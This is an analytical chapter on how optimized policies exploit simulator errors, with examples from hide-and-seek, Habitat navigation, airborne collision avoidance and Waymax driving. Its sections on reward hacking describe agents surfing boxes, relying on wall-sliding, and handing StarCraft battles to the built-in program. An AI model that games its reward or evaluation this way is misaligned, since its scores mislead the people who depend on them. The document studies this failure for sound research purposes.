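Hiders also learned to get rid of ramps. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, explain that a hider could push a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, and the engine's contact calculation would let it pass through the wall. Seekers exploited the physics too. According to the trade site Packt Hub, OpenAI was surprised that seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues penalized both teams for taking an object out of the play area. Such a penalty discourages ramp removal but doesn't correct the contact error that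 allows it.

They used a similar penalty of −10 for agents that strayed too far outside an 18-meter square. Without a boundary, hiders could pick up something to hide behind and run away with it forever. Packt Hub's summary says that hiders learned this "in rare cases", while Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. Both may be true, because a rarely learned strategy can still win every time, but the two accounts give quite different impressions of how common the problem was.

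### Stories as evidence

Most of the stories in *AI Finds A Way* are new and come directly from the researchers involved. In one, Batra and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid robot to learn as many different gaits as possible, classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Training usually ends a run as soon as the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves time and makes learning more stable. The researchers removed this rule to see what would happen. The robot immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly ever touching the floor.

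Dharna and colleagues describe this as an exploit of bugs in a physics engine, but the researchers who ran the experiment mention no bug. They had removed a rule, and the robot did something the rule used to prevent. A real humanoid might also scoot along on its hips, depending on the friction of the floor and the strength of its joints. Similarly, when Sims first selected creatures for speed on land, he got tall, stiff ones that fell over, as a real tower would. In such cases the score rewards the wrong behavior, and a more accurate simulator would make no difference. Lehman and colleagues sort their stories into four groups, only one of which consists of software and hardware bugs. Later sections cover StarCraft players that left the area where the simulator let them control their units, and a policy that exploited errors in a learned model of the game Doom.

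The physics stories prove that optimization can find and exploit errors that the simulator's developers had missed, and that this happens with different algorithms and engines. They can't show how often it happens, because they are selected anecdotes and nobody counted the projects in which nothing of the kind occurred. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26. They asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also approached researchers who they thought might have one.

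OpenAI's post about hide-and-seek says that agents find unintended ways to exploit an environment or engine "quite often". This is an experienced team's impression, and the post gives no count. Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The original paper, OpenAI's post, press reports, the 2026 collection and the introductions of other papers all describe the same box-surfing experiment.

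These physics stories also include no real-world trials. Nobody needs a trial to know that a creature that swims by exploiting rounding errors would fail outside the simulator, but without trials the stories can't show how optimistic a simulator's failure rates are. Measuring that requires running the same policies on the same task in a simulator and on a real machine.

### Nine policies in a scanned room

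Habitat is a simulator for robots that navigate buildings. In 2019 its developers used it to run the Habitat Challenge, a competition that ranked navigation policies entirely in simulation. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) asked whether the policies would have ranked the same on a real robot.

The experiment used a 6.5 by 10 meter room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, from easy to hard. Each arrangement was scanned with a 3D camera and loaded into the simulator Habitat, so that the simulated and real robots faced the same obstacles. The robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot, was given the distance and direction to a goal and had to reach it. At each step it could move forward 25 cm, turn 30° left or right, or stop. A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal, and as a failure if it took more than 200 steps.

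All nine policies had trained in Habitat for 500 million steps each, on scans of other buildings. Each took as input either measured depth, a color image, or depth estimated from a color image. Three had trained under the competition's settings and six under modified ones. In each arrangement, each policy made each of five trips three times. This gave 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours, and 405 simulated ones.

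Under the competition's settings, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. Kadian and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the nine policies' simulated and real scores. They call this the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, and for success rates it was only 0.18.

The researchers traced the cause to Habitat, which let a robot that hit a wall slide along it instead of stopping. The policies had learned to cut corners by sliding, but the real robot stopped whenever its bump sensors touched something. Sliding also distorted a second score, which is 0 for a failed run and the shortest possible distance divided by the distance traveled for a successful one. When a robot slid around a corner, Habitat recorded only the straight line between its positions before and after, even if that line went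 through the wall, so some routes appeared shorter than the shortest possible one.

The researchers' table gives this second score for every policy. All simulated scores here are from the scanned room. "Noise" means random errors in the robot's movements during training, and a noise level of 1.0 is the level measured on real robots.

| What the policy saw | Sliding in training | Noise in training | Real robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
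|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | off | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | off | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | off | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | off | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Color image | off | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Color image | off | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Depth | on | 0 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | on | 0 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
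| Color image | on | 0 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

On average, the policies scored 0.57 on the real robot and 0.67 in the simulator with sliding. Turning sliding off lowered the simulated average to 0.52, so it went from 0.10 above the real average to 0.05 below it. The correlation between simulated and real scores rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.844.

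The ranking improved as well. Nine policies form 36 pairs, and in nine of these pairs the policy with the better simulated score did worse on the real robot. Without sliding, the number of reversals fell to five. Eight of the original nine are visible in the table's rounded scores. Five of those eight involve the last two policies, which had trained with sliding and each scored 0.80 in simulation, ahead of policies that did better on the real robot.

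The whole improvement from 0.18 to 0.844 came from turning off sliding. Kadian and colleagues also changed several of the competition's other settings, but they did so before measuring the 0.18. They changed the simulated robot's radius from 10 to 17.5 cm and its height from 1.5 m to 61 cm, matched its camera to the real one, limited its depth readings to 10 m, and increased each turn from 10° to 30° because of errors in locating the real robot. They also reduced the maximum number of steps from 500 to 200 and allowed at most 40 collisions per run. After measuring the 0.18, they tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of noise. The best combination had no sliding and no noise. The competition had no noise either, so the only difference was sliding.

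These correlations are uncertain because they come from only nine policies. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. The first is low partly because most policies had almost the same simulated success rate, which left little variation to correlate. The 0.844 is probably slightly too high, since the researchers chose the best of 22 combinations using the same real runs. This worries me less because the change has a physical justification: the real robot stops when it hits a wall. The simulator was also sensitive to errors in the scan, and deleting 5% of the small triangles that made up the scanned surfaces reduced the correlation by 23%.

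The table also allows a rough test of whether training with an error makes the simulator's results more optimistic. With sliding on, the three policies that had trained with it averaged 0.77 in the simulator and 0.61 on the robot, a difference of 0.16, compared with 0.08 for the other six. The larger difference is consistent with the first three having learned to depend on sliding, but they had also trained without noise, and three policies are a very small sample.

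The three policies that trained with sliding scored slightly higher on average on the real robot than the other six, which averaged 0.55, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". Perhaps the test room, which was empty except for large cardboard boxes, gave them few chances to exploit it. In simulated buildings with furniture, turning sliding off reduced the average score of these three from 0.61 to 0.34, and that of the other six from 0.63 to 0.46. The policies that had trained with sliding therefore depended on it more in those buildings, but nobody ran the robot there, so their real scores are unknown.

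### Errors that look like skill

Anyone who watches a video of box surfing can see that something is wrong. Feldt's landing programs looked suspicious because they performed too well too early. Sliding is much harder to notice, because a robot that brushes along a wall while turning a corner appears to be handling a tight space competently. Several other simulators and game engines also allow sliding, since it makes movement smoother for human players. Kadian and colleagues discovered the problem through the comparison with a real robot, after the competition had already taken place with sliding enabled.

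A small error in friction may be impossible to see. Suppose the parcel robot drives at 2 m/s and has to stop for a pedestrian. Its stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration of gravity. With MetaUrban's simulated coefficient of 0.7, it needs 29 cm. If the reward favors fast deliveries, training will teach the robot to brake late, for example 39 cm from the pedestrian, so that it stops 10 cm short. On video this looks like precise driving. On a wet sidewalk with a coefficient of 0.5, the robot needs 41 cm and hits the pedestrian at 0.4 m/s.

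A cautious policy that brakes a meter earlier would be safe on both surfaces, so the wrong friction coefficient would not affect its failure rate. Training removes that safety margin because the simulator never penalizes late braking. The policy can then have a simulated failure rate of zero but collide frequently in the rain, even though none of its movements look odd. Such an error is unlikely to appear in a collection of surprising anecdotes because nobody notices anything unusual until the robot is on the street, and even then people may attribute the collisions to the weather.

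Developers can find some hidden errors in the simulator without a real robot. If they halve the time step and the failure rate changes noticeably, the policy's results depend on errors in integration or contact. They can also log the total energy and look for increases that the motors didn't cause. Neither check would reveal a wrong friction coefficient, because the engine correctly calculates the stopping distance from the coefficient it was given. To find that error, developers have to measure how well the robot's wheels grip a real surface, such as a wet sidewalk.

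## Idealized sensors, delays and human operators

A simulator computes where the robot is, so it can give the policy the exact position. A real robot has to estimate its position from sensors, and many simulators leave out the error in that estimate. They may also leave out the noise in a camera image, the delay between a command and a movement, or the chance that a human operator ignores a warning. A policy can come to depend on any of these omissions without doing anything that looks like cheating.

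### A robot that knows where it is

In the Habitat experiment, the simulated robot received its exact location and heading at every step. The real LoCoBot had to estimate them with onboard sensors that count wheel rotations and measure accelerations, and the errors added up because the robot stops and starts after every action. Kadian and colleagues therefore replaced its grasping arm with a lidar, a laser scanner whose readings let software locate the robot by its surroundings. In 45 tests checked with a measuring tape, the onboard sensors were off by about 40 cm on average and the lidar by about 7 cm.

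Suppose the position errors are normally distributed and equally likely in every direction, and the robot stops exactly where it estimates the goal to be. It would stop within the required 20 cm of the goal in about 18% of runs with an average error of 40 cm, and in 99.8% with an average error of 7 cm. In a simulator with exact positions it would succeed every time, so the simulated rate does not show that success depends on a good lidar.

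Kadian and colleagues didn't run their policies on the onboard sensors alone, so the real loss could differ from this calculation. The high correlation they found after turning off sliding applies to a robot with an accurate lidar. The lidar also determined whether a run had succeeded. If it placed the robot 5 cm too close to the goal, the error affected both the policy and the scoring, and a run that ended 22 cm away could count as a success.

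Real cameras caused less trouble in that room. With sliding off, the three policies that used measured depth averaged 0.64 in the simulator and 0.66 on the robot, on the score that rewards short routes. The three that used color images averaged 0.46 in both. Those that estimated depth from color scored 0.46 in the simulator and 0.59 on the robot. But the simulated images came from a flawed 3D scan, so this comparison doesn't show what happens to a policy trained on perfect images.

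### Why a policy gives up its margins

Suppose the shortest route takes the parcel robot close to a lamppost. If the simulator supplies exact positions, a clearance of 1 cm is as safe as one of 30 cm, and the robot will learn to use the smaller one if it saves time. If its sideways position error on a real sidewalk has a standard deviation of 7 cm, the robot would touch the post on 44% of passes at 1 cm and on about 1 in 100,000 at 30 cm.

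Delays use up margins in the same way. The robot in the earlier braking example stops from 2 m/s with 10 cm to spare, and at that speed it covers 10 cm in 0.05 seconds. If the brakes respond after 0.1 seconds, the robot hits the pedestrian at about 1.2 m/s, even on dry ground.

If a simulator gives the robot exact positions and instant brakes, a cautious policy and a careless one both get a perfect score. The robot's observations are always correct, so how it would act on wrong ones doesn't affect the result in training or in testing, even on new maps from the same simulator.

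Developers can add noise to the simulator, but the noise model is another assumption. Six of the Habitat policies form three pairs that differ only in how much movement noise they trained with. In each pair, the policy trained with more noise scored 0.11 to 0.15 higher on the real robot. The same policies also did better in a simulator without any noise, so they may have been better navigators in general rather than better prepared for real noise. The simulator predicted real scores best with the noise turned off, so Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model didn't match conditions in the room.

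### Hand-written advice for pilots

Aviation is a closer comparison, because researchers have run a hand-written system and an optimized one through the same simulated encounters. Regulators require all large transport aircraft to carry TCAS II, the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft to track their distance, direction and altitude. When a collision seems possible within the next minute, it issues an *advisory* to the pilots to change their vertical speed. "Climb", for example, means to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Advisories work only if the pilots follow them, because TCAS II doesn't fly the aircraft.

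The rules start by dividing the distance to another aircraft by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. If the aircraft is 5 nautical miles away and the distance is shrinking at 600 knots, the two will meet in 30 seconds if nothing changes. TCAS II issues an advisory if the projected separation is too small and this time falls below a threshold, which ranges from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude.

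*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes how engineers developed the TCAS II rules over several decades. They simulated large numbers of encounters, studied those that went badly, changed the rules by hand and simulated again. By 2010 nobody could say what justified some of the rules, and a repair to one part of the logic had caused unexpected effects in others. TCAS II is therefore also a policy that people selected by its simulated results, although no algorithm trained it.

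### Computing the advice

Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed that engineers build models of aircraft, sensors and pilots, and let a computer find the best advice for each situation. This approach led to the ACAS X family of systems. ACAS Xa, the version for large commercial aircraft, is intended to succeed TCAS II. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) names noisy sensors and unpredictable pilots among the main difficulties in building such a system.

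The computation uses *dynamic programming*, which works backward from the moment when the aircraft meet. Let s be the situation, such as the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds and the current advisory, and let a be the advice. With k seconds left, the expected cost of giving advice a is

J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J_(k−1)(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost of the advice, T is the probability that situation s′ follows one second later, and the minimum is the cost of the best advice from s′. The sum runs over all possible next situations. At k = 0 the cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. The computer fills in a table for k = 1 from the values for k = 0, then for k = 2, and so on. In flight, the system looks up the situation and gives the advice with the lowest expected cost.

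In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer computed such a table for a research prototype in 2.5 minutes. An initial advisory cost 0.01, so preventing one near collision was worth about 100 alerts. In one example, the expected cost was 0.044 for a descend advisory, 0.055 for a climb advisory and 0.046 for no advisory, so the system advised a descent. The two lowest costs differed by only 0.002, so a slightly different model could have reversed the decision.

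### What the table assumes about pilots

Earlier prototypes assumed that pilots respond to every alert in a fixed way. In the international standard model for evaluating collision avoidance systems, pilots react 5 seconds after a first advisory and 2.5 seconds after a changed one, with a vertical acceleration of 0.25 g in most cases. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer instead gave the pilot a 1 in 6 chance of responding at each second. The average delay is still 5 seconds, but about 13% of pilots have not reacted after 10 seconds.

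They compared two assumptions about how the pilot responds when the advice changes. In their simpler model, the pilot switches to the new advice at once with a probability of 1/4 and otherwise stops following any advice. In the more detailed model, the pilot also switches with a probability of 1/4 but otherwise continues the old maneuver.

The two models produced different tables. For two aircraft in level flight, with one pilot already following an advisory to descend, the table from the simpler model never called for a steeper descent, because the request would probably make the pilot stop descending. The table from the more detailed model called for one in some situations. It also reversed the advice over a wider range of situations, to allow for pilots who would keep descending for a while. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer report that tables based on probabilistic pilots were significantly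 more robust than tables that assumed a fixed response.

Real pilots differ from both models. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, 2023) reviews records of how pilots respond to advisories. One analysis of about 81,000 encounters near 20 large American airports found that, excluding parallel approaches, pilots responded to 62% of initial advisories to climb or descend. Another, of 1,176 advisories in Europe, found that 8 seconds after a first advisory, pilots had ignored it or done the opposite in 10% of all cases and in 27% of cases where it told them to climb or descend. In a survey, pilots' most common reason for not following an advisory was that they had seen the other aircraft or were already avoiding it, so not every ignored advisory is dangerous.

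Parts of the model other than the pilots can also be wrong. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) examines how well optimized advice tolerates an inaccurate model, which could make the system vulnerable in service. A test of this kind uses one model to compute the table and another to simulate encounters. It can reveal only sensitivity to the errors its designers think to test, so the choice of errors matters as much as the number of runs.

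### Tuning and validation

Engineers test ACAS Xa in simulations that differ from the probabilistic model that produces its table, but this does not necessarily make the evaluation independent. For their example encounter, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer used a generator based on nine months of radar data, and the simulated pilots always responded to a first advisory after exactly 5 seconds.

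But the test simulations also influence the table, because engineers who dislike the results change the costs or other parts of the system, recompute the table and simulate again. Early versions had costs only for near collisions and for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. According to Stroeve, acceptable performance later required considerably more cost terms. Kyle Smith (2013) used a statistical approximation of simulated results to tune ACAS X for closely spaced parallel runways, where TCAS II alerts so often that pilots frequently suppress its advisories.

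Other simulations support approval by regulators. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compares a revised version of ACAS Xa with TCAS II on simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. According to Stroeve's summary, the revised system reduced the risk by 16% to 24% if the pilots followed the advice and by 47% if one crew did not, with about 60% fewer advisories.

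Encounter models for such studies draw on a lot of real data. For example, one American model used 5.8 million encounters recorded by 180 radars over 90 days. The models of altimeters and pilots have received less attention. Validation studies have mostly simulated exact sensors and standard pilots, then corrected the results for altimeter errors. If the tuning used the same shortcuts, a separate validation study would miss the same problems, even with thirty billion simulated hours.

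### Altimeter errors after the fact

Engineers usually correct for altimeter error after simulating an encounter with exact altitudes. They record the vertical distance at which the simulated aircraft pass, assume that the true distance differs from it by a random altimeter error, and calculate the probability that the true distance is below 100 feet. At 12,000 feet, the error of one altimeter has a standard deviation of about 54 feet, and the combined error of two has a standard deviation of 54 × √2 ≈ 76 feet. If the simulated aircraft pass 684 feet apart, a near collision would require an error of more than seven standard deviations, so the correction adds practically nothing to the estimated risk.

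This assumes that the altimeter error leaves the advice unchanged, but the system reads the faulty altitude and may give different advice. Stroeve simulated an encounter between two aircraft with TCAS II in which only one crew responded. In one run, sensor errors led TCAS II to advise that crew to level off and then climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart. With other errors, it advised the crew to keep descending and then to descend faster, and the aircraft passed 53 feet apart. In 20 runs of this encounter, near collisions occurred 13 times under TCAS II and 5 times under ACAS Xa.

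To measure the effect, Stroeve generated sets of 50,000 encounters in which the aircraft would come within 500 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically if nobody intervened. Each encounter ran once with exact sensors, so that the usual correction could be applied, and 20 times with random altimeter errors fed into the collision avoidance system. All pilots responded in the standard way. Almost no encounters on straight flight paths ended in a near collision. The table gives the share that did in the other sets.

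| Flight paths | System | Error added afterward | Error during the run | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | TCAS II | 0.196% | 0.207% | 5.3% |
| Turns | ACAS Xa | 0.0040% | 0.0066% | 38.8% |
| Changes in vertical speed | TCAS II | 0.163% | 0.176% | 7.4% |
| Changes in vertical speed | ACAS Xa | 0.132% | 0.159% | 17.0% |
| Both | TCAS II | 0.365% | 0.386% | 5.4% |
| Both | ACAS Xa | 0.366% | 0.404% | 9.4% |

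The usual method underestimated the rate in all six cases, and the relative error was larger for ACAS Xa in each set. The 38.8% underestimate for ACAS Xa is the least certain, because it is based on 66 near collisions in a million runs. Some of these probably came from repeated runs of the same encounters, which would make the uncertainty larger than the published interval. In absolute terms, that underestimate is about 26 near collisions per million encounters, compared with 110 for TCAS II in the same set. In the other two sets, the absolute underestimate is about twice as large for ACAS Xa as for TCAS II.

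Both columns come from simulations, so the difference between them doesn't measure optimism, only the part of the error that comes from one simplification.

### Selection or sensitivity?

The results fit the argument that selection favors policies whose simulated failure rates are too low. Stroeve suggests that this may explain the larger underestimate for ACAS Xa. If engineers tuned ACAS Xa with the usual altimeter correction, some versions would have looked safer than they were because the correction missed their failures, and repeated tuning would tend to keep those versions. In a later paper, *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve writes that engineers can also tune hand-written rules to a biased simulation, but that expert judgment about what the rules mean helps limit the bias.

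However, ACAS Xa might react more strongly to sensor errors for reasons unrelated to tuning. A table that divides situations finely may change its advice after a small change in measured altitude, even in its first version. ACAS Xa also tends to separate aircraft by more than TCAS II does, averaging 1,079 feet on straight paths compared with 870. At such distances an altimeter error matters mainly by changing the advice, an effect the usual correction leaves out. The correction would then underestimate the risk more for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II, even if nobody had used the correction for tuning.

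Other results in Stroeve's simulations confirm that ACAS Xa is more sensitive to sensor errors than TCAS II, at least when aircraft change their vertical speed. In those encounters, ACAS Xa with exact sensors had 32% fewer near collisions than TCAS II, and 38% fewer if the aircraft also turned. With errors in altitude, distance and direction, these advantages shrank to 11% and 13%. An evaluation with exact sensors would have overstated the benefit of the optimized system about threefold. This too has two possible explanations, since tuning without sensor errors can itself make a system sensitive to them.

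One result fits the tuning explanation less well. In encounters with both turns and changes in vertical speed, ACAS Xa had near collisions in 0.404% of runs with altimeter errors alone, but only 0.343% when Stroeve added errors in distance and direction. If the table were closely fitted to perfect sensors, we would expect the added errors to raise the rate. Stroeve found that they caused near collisions in some runs but prevented more than they caused.

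Selection is a plausible explanation for ACAS Xa's underestimate, but a comparison of only two systems that differ in nearly everything can't settle whether it is the cause. If ACAS Xa's development history showed that the underestimate was small in the first table and grew with each round of tuning, selection would be the likely cause. If the underestimate was there from the start, the way the table makes its decisions would be a better explanation. A more direct experiment would tune two copies of the system for the same number of rounds, one with the usual correction and the other with errors during the runs, and then compare their underestimates.

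Stroeve recommends simulating sensor errors during the encounter, which would correct the underestimate whatever its cause. The later paper also argues that the simulations for approval should use different sensors and pilots, as well as different encounters, from the designers' simulations.

### Pilots who do not respond

The choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa mattered much less than what the pilots did. Stroeve repeated the simulations with all sensor errors included, under five assumptions about pilots. The figures are again the percentage of encounters that ended in a near collision.

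| Flight paths | System | Both respond, standard timing | Both respond, varied timing | 10% ignore first advice, may reconsider | 10% ignore all advice | One crew never responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | TCAS II | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.12 | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| Straight | ACAS Xa | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.03 | 0.22 |
| Turns | TCAS II | 0.208 | 0.234 | 0.39 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Turns | ACAS Xa | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.31 | 1.19 | 1.03 |
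| Changes in vertical speed | TCAS II | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.47 | 1.63 | 2.13 |
| Changes in vertical speed | ACAS Xa | 0.160 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 1.54 | 1.53 |
| Both | TCAS II | 0.393 | 0.463 | 0.76 | 1.95 | 3.33 |
| Both | ACAS Xa | 0.343 | 0.489 | 0.95 | 2.11 | 3.98 |

In the two columns with 10%, each crew decides independently, and its timing also varies. If a tenth of crews ignore all advice, the rate is 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points higher than with standard pilots. ACAS Xa and TCAS II differ by at most about 0.2 points in either column. In encounters with turns, TCAS II had 44 times as many near collisions as ACAS Xa when both crews responded in the standard way, but almost the same number when one crew never responded.

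In one set of encounters, which involved turns and changes in vertical speed, ACAS Xa did better than TCAS II with standard pilots. It did slightly worse than TCAS II when the pilots' delays and accelerations varied, even though they all still followed the advice.

Validation studies have usually combined two simulations to represent pilots who don't respond. If R is the probability that pilots respond, the formula is

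near-collision rate = R × (rate if both crews respond) + (1 − R) × (rate if one crew never responds)

The formula has no term for encounters in which neither crew responds. For straight paths with TCAS II and R = 0.9, it gives 0.05%, while Stroeve's simulation with crews who ignore all advice gives 1.11%. Most of the difference comes from the missing term. If each crew ignores the advice with a probability of 0.1, both do so in 1% of encounters, and these encounters were set up to end in a near collision unless somebody acted.

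These figures are not forecasts for real traffic, because every simulated encounter was dangerous, all took place around 12,000 feet, and turns and changes in vertical speed were much more common than in real flight. Stroeve used a development version of ACAS Xa without some of the position data it can receive, and draws no final conclusion about which system is safer. The effect of pilots also depends on the assumed 10%, and on whether two crews in the same situation decide independently.

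Operators who always comply can also cause trouble, so removing an idealization can lower a simulated failure rate. ACAS Xu, a related system for drones, guides remote pilots away from other aircraft well before a collision threatens. Stroeve's later paper simulates two drones converging at 45° and the same speed, with exact sensors and one remote pilot who strictly follows the guidance after a 12-second delay. The drone turns away, turns back toward its route, meets the other drone again and never gets past it. With sensor errors and varied delays, it sometimes turns behind the other drone instead and reaches its route after a detour of only 3.3 km.

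Engineers can sometimes change the real system to match the simulator's assumptions, as Kadian and colleagues did when they put a lidar on their robot. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can follow TCAS advisories, which makes prompt compliance a much safer assumption.

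## Exploiting scripted drivers, opponents and users

A *scripted agent* is a simulated driver, opponent or user that follows fixed rules, such as a pilot who always responds after exactly 5 seconds. Unlike a curb, a scripted agent reacts to what the policy does, so the policy can learn to provoke reactions that help it, even if a real person would react later, differently or not at all.

### A driver who always brakes

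A simulated car needs other cars to share the road with, and many driving simulators control these with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The physicists Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published it in 2000 to study traffic jams. It calculates how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind the car ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v0)^4 − (s*/s)^2]

s* = s0 + v × T + v × Δv / (2 × √(a × b))

The driver's speed is v, and v0 is the speed they would choose on an empty road. The gap to the car ahead is s, and Δv is the speed at which that gap is shrinking. The desired gap s* is the sum of a minimum distance s0, the distance the car covers in T seconds, and a margin that grows if the driver is catching up. The constants a and b are the driver's strongest acceleration and a comfortable rate of braking. On an empty road, s is so large that the last term is close to zero, and the car speeds up until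 v reaches v0. In traffic, the car brakes when the gap is too short for its speed.

A driver with v0 = 15 m/s, a = 1 m/s², b = 1.5 m/s², s0 = 2 m and T = 1.5 seconds settles about 19 m behind a car travelling at a steady 10 m/s, as a careful person might. If the driver is doing 15 m/s when the tested car pulls out 12 m ahead at a constant 5 m/s, the desired gap is about 86 m. The formula then gives a deceleration of about 51 m/s², which is five times the acceleration of gravity and more than any ordinary car can achieve.

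A limit on braking makes the simulated car more realistic, but the scripted driver still reacts instantly. Braking at 6 m/s², the driver loses 8.3 m of the gap before the speeds match, and misses the tested car by 3.7 m. A human driver who takes one second to react has 2 m left when the braking starts, and hits the tested car at a relative speed of about 8.7 m/s, or 31 km/h.

A policy can learn to rely on the scripted driver in four steps:

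1. Early in training, the policy acts almost at random and sometimes pulls out in front of another car.
2. The scripted driver brakes in time, so the policy receives no penalty.
3. The algorithm learns that pulling out into a gap of 12 m is as safe as waiting for one of 50 m.
4. If the reward also favors progress, cutting in scores better than waiting, and the policy does it more and more often.

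### Changing the other drivers

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens to such a policy when the other drivers change. Waymax is a driving simulator from the self-driving car company Waymo. Each run starts from one second of recorded city traffic and simulates the next eight seconds. The simulator can control the other road users in two ways. Under *log playback*, they repeat their recorded movements and do not react to the tested car. With IDM, the other cars follow their recorded paths but adjust their speed to avoid hitting the car ahead.

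Fu and colleagues trained policies with a deep Q-network, an algorithm that learns how much reward to expect from each action. A policy lost one point for every step in which it was in a collision or off the road. It received no reward for progress, which is the distance driven along the route relative to the recorded car. They trained some policies with IDM drivers and others with log playback, then tested each policy in both kinds of traffic.

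| Other drivers in training | Other drivers in evaluation | Runs with a collision | Runs off the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log playback | Log playback | 8.67% | 5.16% | 194% |
| Log playback | IDM | 4.91% | 4.31% | 215% |
| IDM | Log playback | 25.15% | 4.91% | 163% |
| IDM | IDM | 6.50% | 3.74% | 178% |

Swapping the two columns would attribute the 25.15% to the other policy. A separate table, in which every policy faced IDM drivers, shows which column is which. It lists 6.50% for the policy trained with IDM and 4.91% for the one trained under log playback.

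The policy trained with IDM drivers collided in 6.50% of runs with those drivers and in 25.15% of runs under log playback. Fu and colleagues write that the second rate is over four times the first, but the printed averages give a ratio of 3.9. They attribute the difference to IDM drivers stopping for the tested car, which gives the policy less reason to learn to avoid collisions itself. This is the third of the four steps, and the fourth is missing because the reward did not favor progress. Fu and colleagues report collision rates rather than maneuvers, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the policy had learned to cut in.

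Log playback is also harder in itself. The policy trained under it could not have learned to rely on IDM drivers, yet its collision rate was 1.8 times as high under playback (8.67%) as with IDM. If the same factor applied to the policy trained with IDM, its rate would have risen from 6.50% to about 11.5%. By this rough calculation, more than half of its collisions under playback came from its dependence on drivers who brake. The true share could be smaller, because the 8.67% was also measured in the simulator the policy was trained in and may be too low.

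Even with IDM drivers, the policy trained under log playback collided less often than the other policy, in 4.91% of runs against 6.50%. Each average comes from only a few training runs, so this difference is less certain than the one between 8.67% and 25.15%. A policy that only imitated the recorded human drivers had a slightly lower collision rate, 4.59%. Fu and colleagues chose simple designs for all these policies and expect that others could improve them considerably, so the rates are weak evidence of how well a carefully developed policy would drive.

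### Replayed drivers cannot get out of the way

The 25.15% collision rate can include crashes that a human driver would avoid, so it is not the real collision rate. Suppose the recorded car drove at a steady 10 m/s with another car 15 m behind it, and the tested policy slows to 8 m/s to give a cyclist more room. A human driver behind would slow down too, but the replayed car keeps to its recorded speed and hits the tested car after 7.5 seconds, just before the run ends. Waymax counts any overlap between two vehicles as a collision, whoever caused it, so slowing down for the cyclist raises the policy's failure rate.

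This makes log playback pessimistic about any policy that drives differently from the recorded car, and the error grows as the two cars get further apart. Even the best policy in the table drove about twice as far along its route as the recorded car, so it soon met traffic that had been recorded without a car in that position. Training under playback can also teach bad habits, since a policy that gets hit from behind whenever it slows down may learn to stay ahead of the traffic. The policies trained under playback drove further than those trained with IDM, but the results varied too much between training runs to show whether this was the reason.

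The IDM rate errs mostly in the other direction, because the scripted drivers are never distracted and react immediately. The real rate may still lie outside the range from 6.50% to 25.15%. IDM drivers in Waymax can't swerve or change lanes, so a person might avoid some collisions that they can't. Log playback can also understate the rate. If a driver in the recording braked to let the Waymo car in, the replayed driver will brake at the same moment for the tested car, however abruptly it pulls out. Both figures also depend on the policy knowing exactly where everybody is.

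Another option is self-play, in which copies of the policy drive all the cars. A later section covers how such policies perform on outside benchmarks.

### StarCraft units that left the field

A policy can also exploit a scripted agent on its own side. Dharna and colleagues include Jakob Foerster's account of early experiments with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which trained agents command small groups of units in the strategy game StarCraft II. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to win battles. When they looked at the behavior, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought for them fairly well.

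The units earned their rewards in battle, but the built-in program did the fighting. The results therefore measured that program's performance and could not show how often the agents would lose if they had to fight on their own. Samvelyan and colleagues, who developed the benchmark, changed the boundary so that the built-in program no longer intervened. Foerster gives no win rates from before and after the change.

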